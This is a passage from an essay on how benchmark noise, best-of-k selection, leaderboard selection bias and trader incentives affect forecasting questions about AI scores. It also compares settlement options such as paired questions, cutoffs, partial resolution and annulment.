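where *d*ₖ is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of *k* draws, in standard deviations. The distribution is symmetrical, so the highest draw lies half that gap above the average. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives 3.078 for ten draws. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs is therefore about 3.1 points above the average. The best of a hundred is about 5 points above.

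Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this noise by running the same systems ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. One system averaged 22.3% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Its best run reached 25.2%, which is 2.9 points above the average, close to the 2.8 that the formula predicts. The scores varied even though they had set the model to choose the most likely next piece of text every time, which should in theory give identical runs.

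Suppose a question had a threshold of 25% for that system. If its scores are normally distributed, a single run passes about 7% of the time, but at least one of ten runs passes about half the time. A ban on PASS@k does not prevent taking the best of ten runs, because each run makes only one attempt at each problem. PASS@k inflates scores far more than taking the best run does. Another system in the study averaged 34.4% and reached 37.0% in its best run, but it scored 52.9% when a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

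A question writer can reduce the noise by resolving the question on the average score of several runs. If a single run has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 0.6. Developers often publish only one run, so somebody has to pay for the other nine.

Comparing many models creates a similar bias even if each runs only once. Some models happen to suit the particular problems in the benchmark, and the leader is likely to be one of them. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's problems and ranking the models on each sample. They estimate that the 79.2% scored by the two tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified is 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, including seven times by less than 0.9 points.

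A forecaster predicting the record should include this bias, since the question will settle on the published 79.2%, but someone using the record to judge the best model's ability should subtract it. Xu and colleagues show that the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of problems, so halving it takes four times as many problems. All else being equal, a benchmark with 43 problems, like the top tier of FrontierMath, would have a bias of roughly 3 points, about 3.4 times as large as SWE-bench Verified's.

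A developer can also test several versions of a model privately and publish only the strongest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies doing this on Arena, the voting site. In its simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Part of such a gain may be real, if the chosen version is better than the others. Polymarket's contract on Claude Mythos had thresholds only 10 points apart, so traders on a contract like that also have to guess how many versions the developer tried.

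### Paying for the run that settles a question

Traders can also pay for a test. When the Manifold market on the maths olympiad jumped to 85% in early 2025, one trader asked who was testing the new o3-mini on the 2024 problems, because results could be ready within a week. If such a test had counted, anyone holding Yes would have had a reason to pay for it.

Suppose a trader buys *N* Yes shares at price π and spends *C* on runs that have a chance *s* of settling the question Yes. If the runs fail, the price falls to π′. The expected profit is

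$$N\,\big[s + (1-s)\,\pi' - \pi\big] - C$$

The system has a 50% chance of passing 25% in ten runs. If the trader holds 1,000 one-dollar shares bought at 30 cents, and the price would fall to 10 cents after a failure, the runs are worth paying for if they cost less than $250 in total. Ten runs on a large benchmark can cost far more than that, so the incentive matters mainly for cheap benchmarks and markets with a lot of money in them.

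A trader who pays for a run may give everyone useful information, but could also repeat the test and publish only the lucky result. The criteria can guard against this by requiring anyone who submits a score to disclose every run. They can do little about a trader who holds No shares and has found a working method, because that trader gains by keeping quiet until the deadline.

The settlement rule determines who can do this, and what forecasters have to predict apart from the model's ability:

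| Rule | Also part of the forecast | Who can influence the result |
|---|---|---|
| Release-time | How the developer will test the model and what it will report | The developer |
| Best by deadline | Whether other people will work on the model and publish in time | Anyone who can pay for runs or withhold a method |
| Capability existed | Which evidence the resolver will accept | Anyone who can produce evidence for the resolver |
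| Fixed protocol | Whether the tester will run the test and keep it unchanged | The tester, and anyone who can get a model tested |

Costa treats a dated forecast about AI as a bundle of claims, including ones about the target, the protocol and how measurements connect across versions of a test. When such a forecast fails, readers can't tell from the score which claim was wrong.

### Paired questions

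One remedy is to write two questions, one on the score at release and one on the best score twelve months later. In the example, A and B would both answer 10% to the first and 65% to the second. The first would resolve No and the second Yes, so each forecaster would receive Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.1225. With numeric questions, the difference between a forecaster's two answers is the improvement they expect after release.

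Metaculus's conditional pair format could isolate that improvement. The relevant question in the pair would be "If M does not pass 50% at release, will it pass within a year?", and the honest forecast is 61%. If M passes at release, Metaculus annuls this question and nobody gets a score for it.

Pairing doubles the work of writing and settling questions, and settling the second one means waiting a year and searching for published results. Because the two outcomes are related, the pair gives less than twice as much evidence about a forecaster's skill as one question. Metaculus sometimes gives closely related questions less weight in its tournaments for this reason. Metaculus also treats the questions in an ordinary group as independent, so a careless forecaster could give the one-year question a lower probability than the release question, which makes no sense.

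### A cut-off for later evidence

A question writer can instead state how long after release new evidence will count. Forecasters then know whether their answer should be closer to 44% or 86%. The writer has to set this period at the start, because changing the meaning of an open question harms people who have already forecast. Any cutoff will still exclude some results. For the June 2023 MATH question, allowing two extra months for publication would have covered the August paper, but its 84.3% score would have counted only if the rules had also allowed code and the version of GPT-4 it used had existed by the deadline.

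Waiting for the cut-off delays everyone's score. Some Metaculus questions avoid a delay by settling on initial results and changing the settlement if the final results differ. This works for elections because such reversals are rare. In the example, M has a 55% chance of failing at release and passing within a year, so the first settlement would probably be wrong. A market would also have to recover money it had already paid out.

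### Partial settlement

On Manifold, a creator can resolve a yes/no market to a probability. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a user called dreev recommends this for events that only partly happened, since 75% may describe them better than Yes or No.

The difficulty with settling at a probability is choosing the number. A settlement at 25% gives A the better Brier score, and one at 50% gives it to B. Sjeyua, a trader on *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?*, considered 50%, 75% and 85% in a single discussion of Greenblatt's ARC-AGI result. Forecasters who expect this kind of settlement have to predict what the resolver will find fair. Metaculus does not allow yes/no questions to settle this way.

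The creator can remove that discretion by fixing the split in advance, for example by basing half of each payout on the release score and half on the best score after a year. M's market would then settle at 50%, and under A and B's shared beliefs a Yes share would be worth 37.5 cents beforehand. But that price is hard to interpret, because traders could be expecting either a fairly strong release with little improvement afterwards or a weak release and a lot of work on prompting.

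### Annulment

If the question is annulled, the resolver doesn't have to decide the answer, and A and B get no score. On Manifold, annulment also reverses every trade, including those of people who correctly predicted a price change and had already sold. According to dreev, people put less work into a forecast if they think annulment is at all likely.

Annulment can also distort forecasts. Suppose the resolver of M's question will annul it if a late result passes 50%, because people will then argue about whether that result counts. A and B both believe there is a 10% chance of a Yes at release, a 55% chance of annulment and a 35% chance of an undisputed No. Only a Yes or a No is scored, so their best forecast is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.35), or about 22%. This is not their probability of a Yes on either the release-time question or the one-year question.

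Metaculus warns about a more extreme version, in which the only realistic outcomes are Yes and annulment. A question about whether a capability existed can end up this way, because a No never becomes final. If the resolver annuls it when no demonstration appears, everyone should forecast close to 100%, whatever they think the model could do.

Annulment also gives traders a free bet. As a commenter on dreev's post points out, a trader who notices an ambiguity can say nothing, buy the side that pays more, and demand annulment if the creator rules the other way. The creator can similarly trade in the market and question the wording only after losing.

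The test dreev suggests is whether the ambiguity was equally likely whichever way the underlying question turned out. Disputes about prompting usually fail it, since people start arguing about scaffolds when somebody has reached the threshold with one. A leaderboard closure is more likely to pass, if the owner shuts the website for reasons unrelated to M's score. In that case, annulling the question wastes forecasters' work but does not favour high or low forecasts, especially if the criteria mentioned the possibility from the start.
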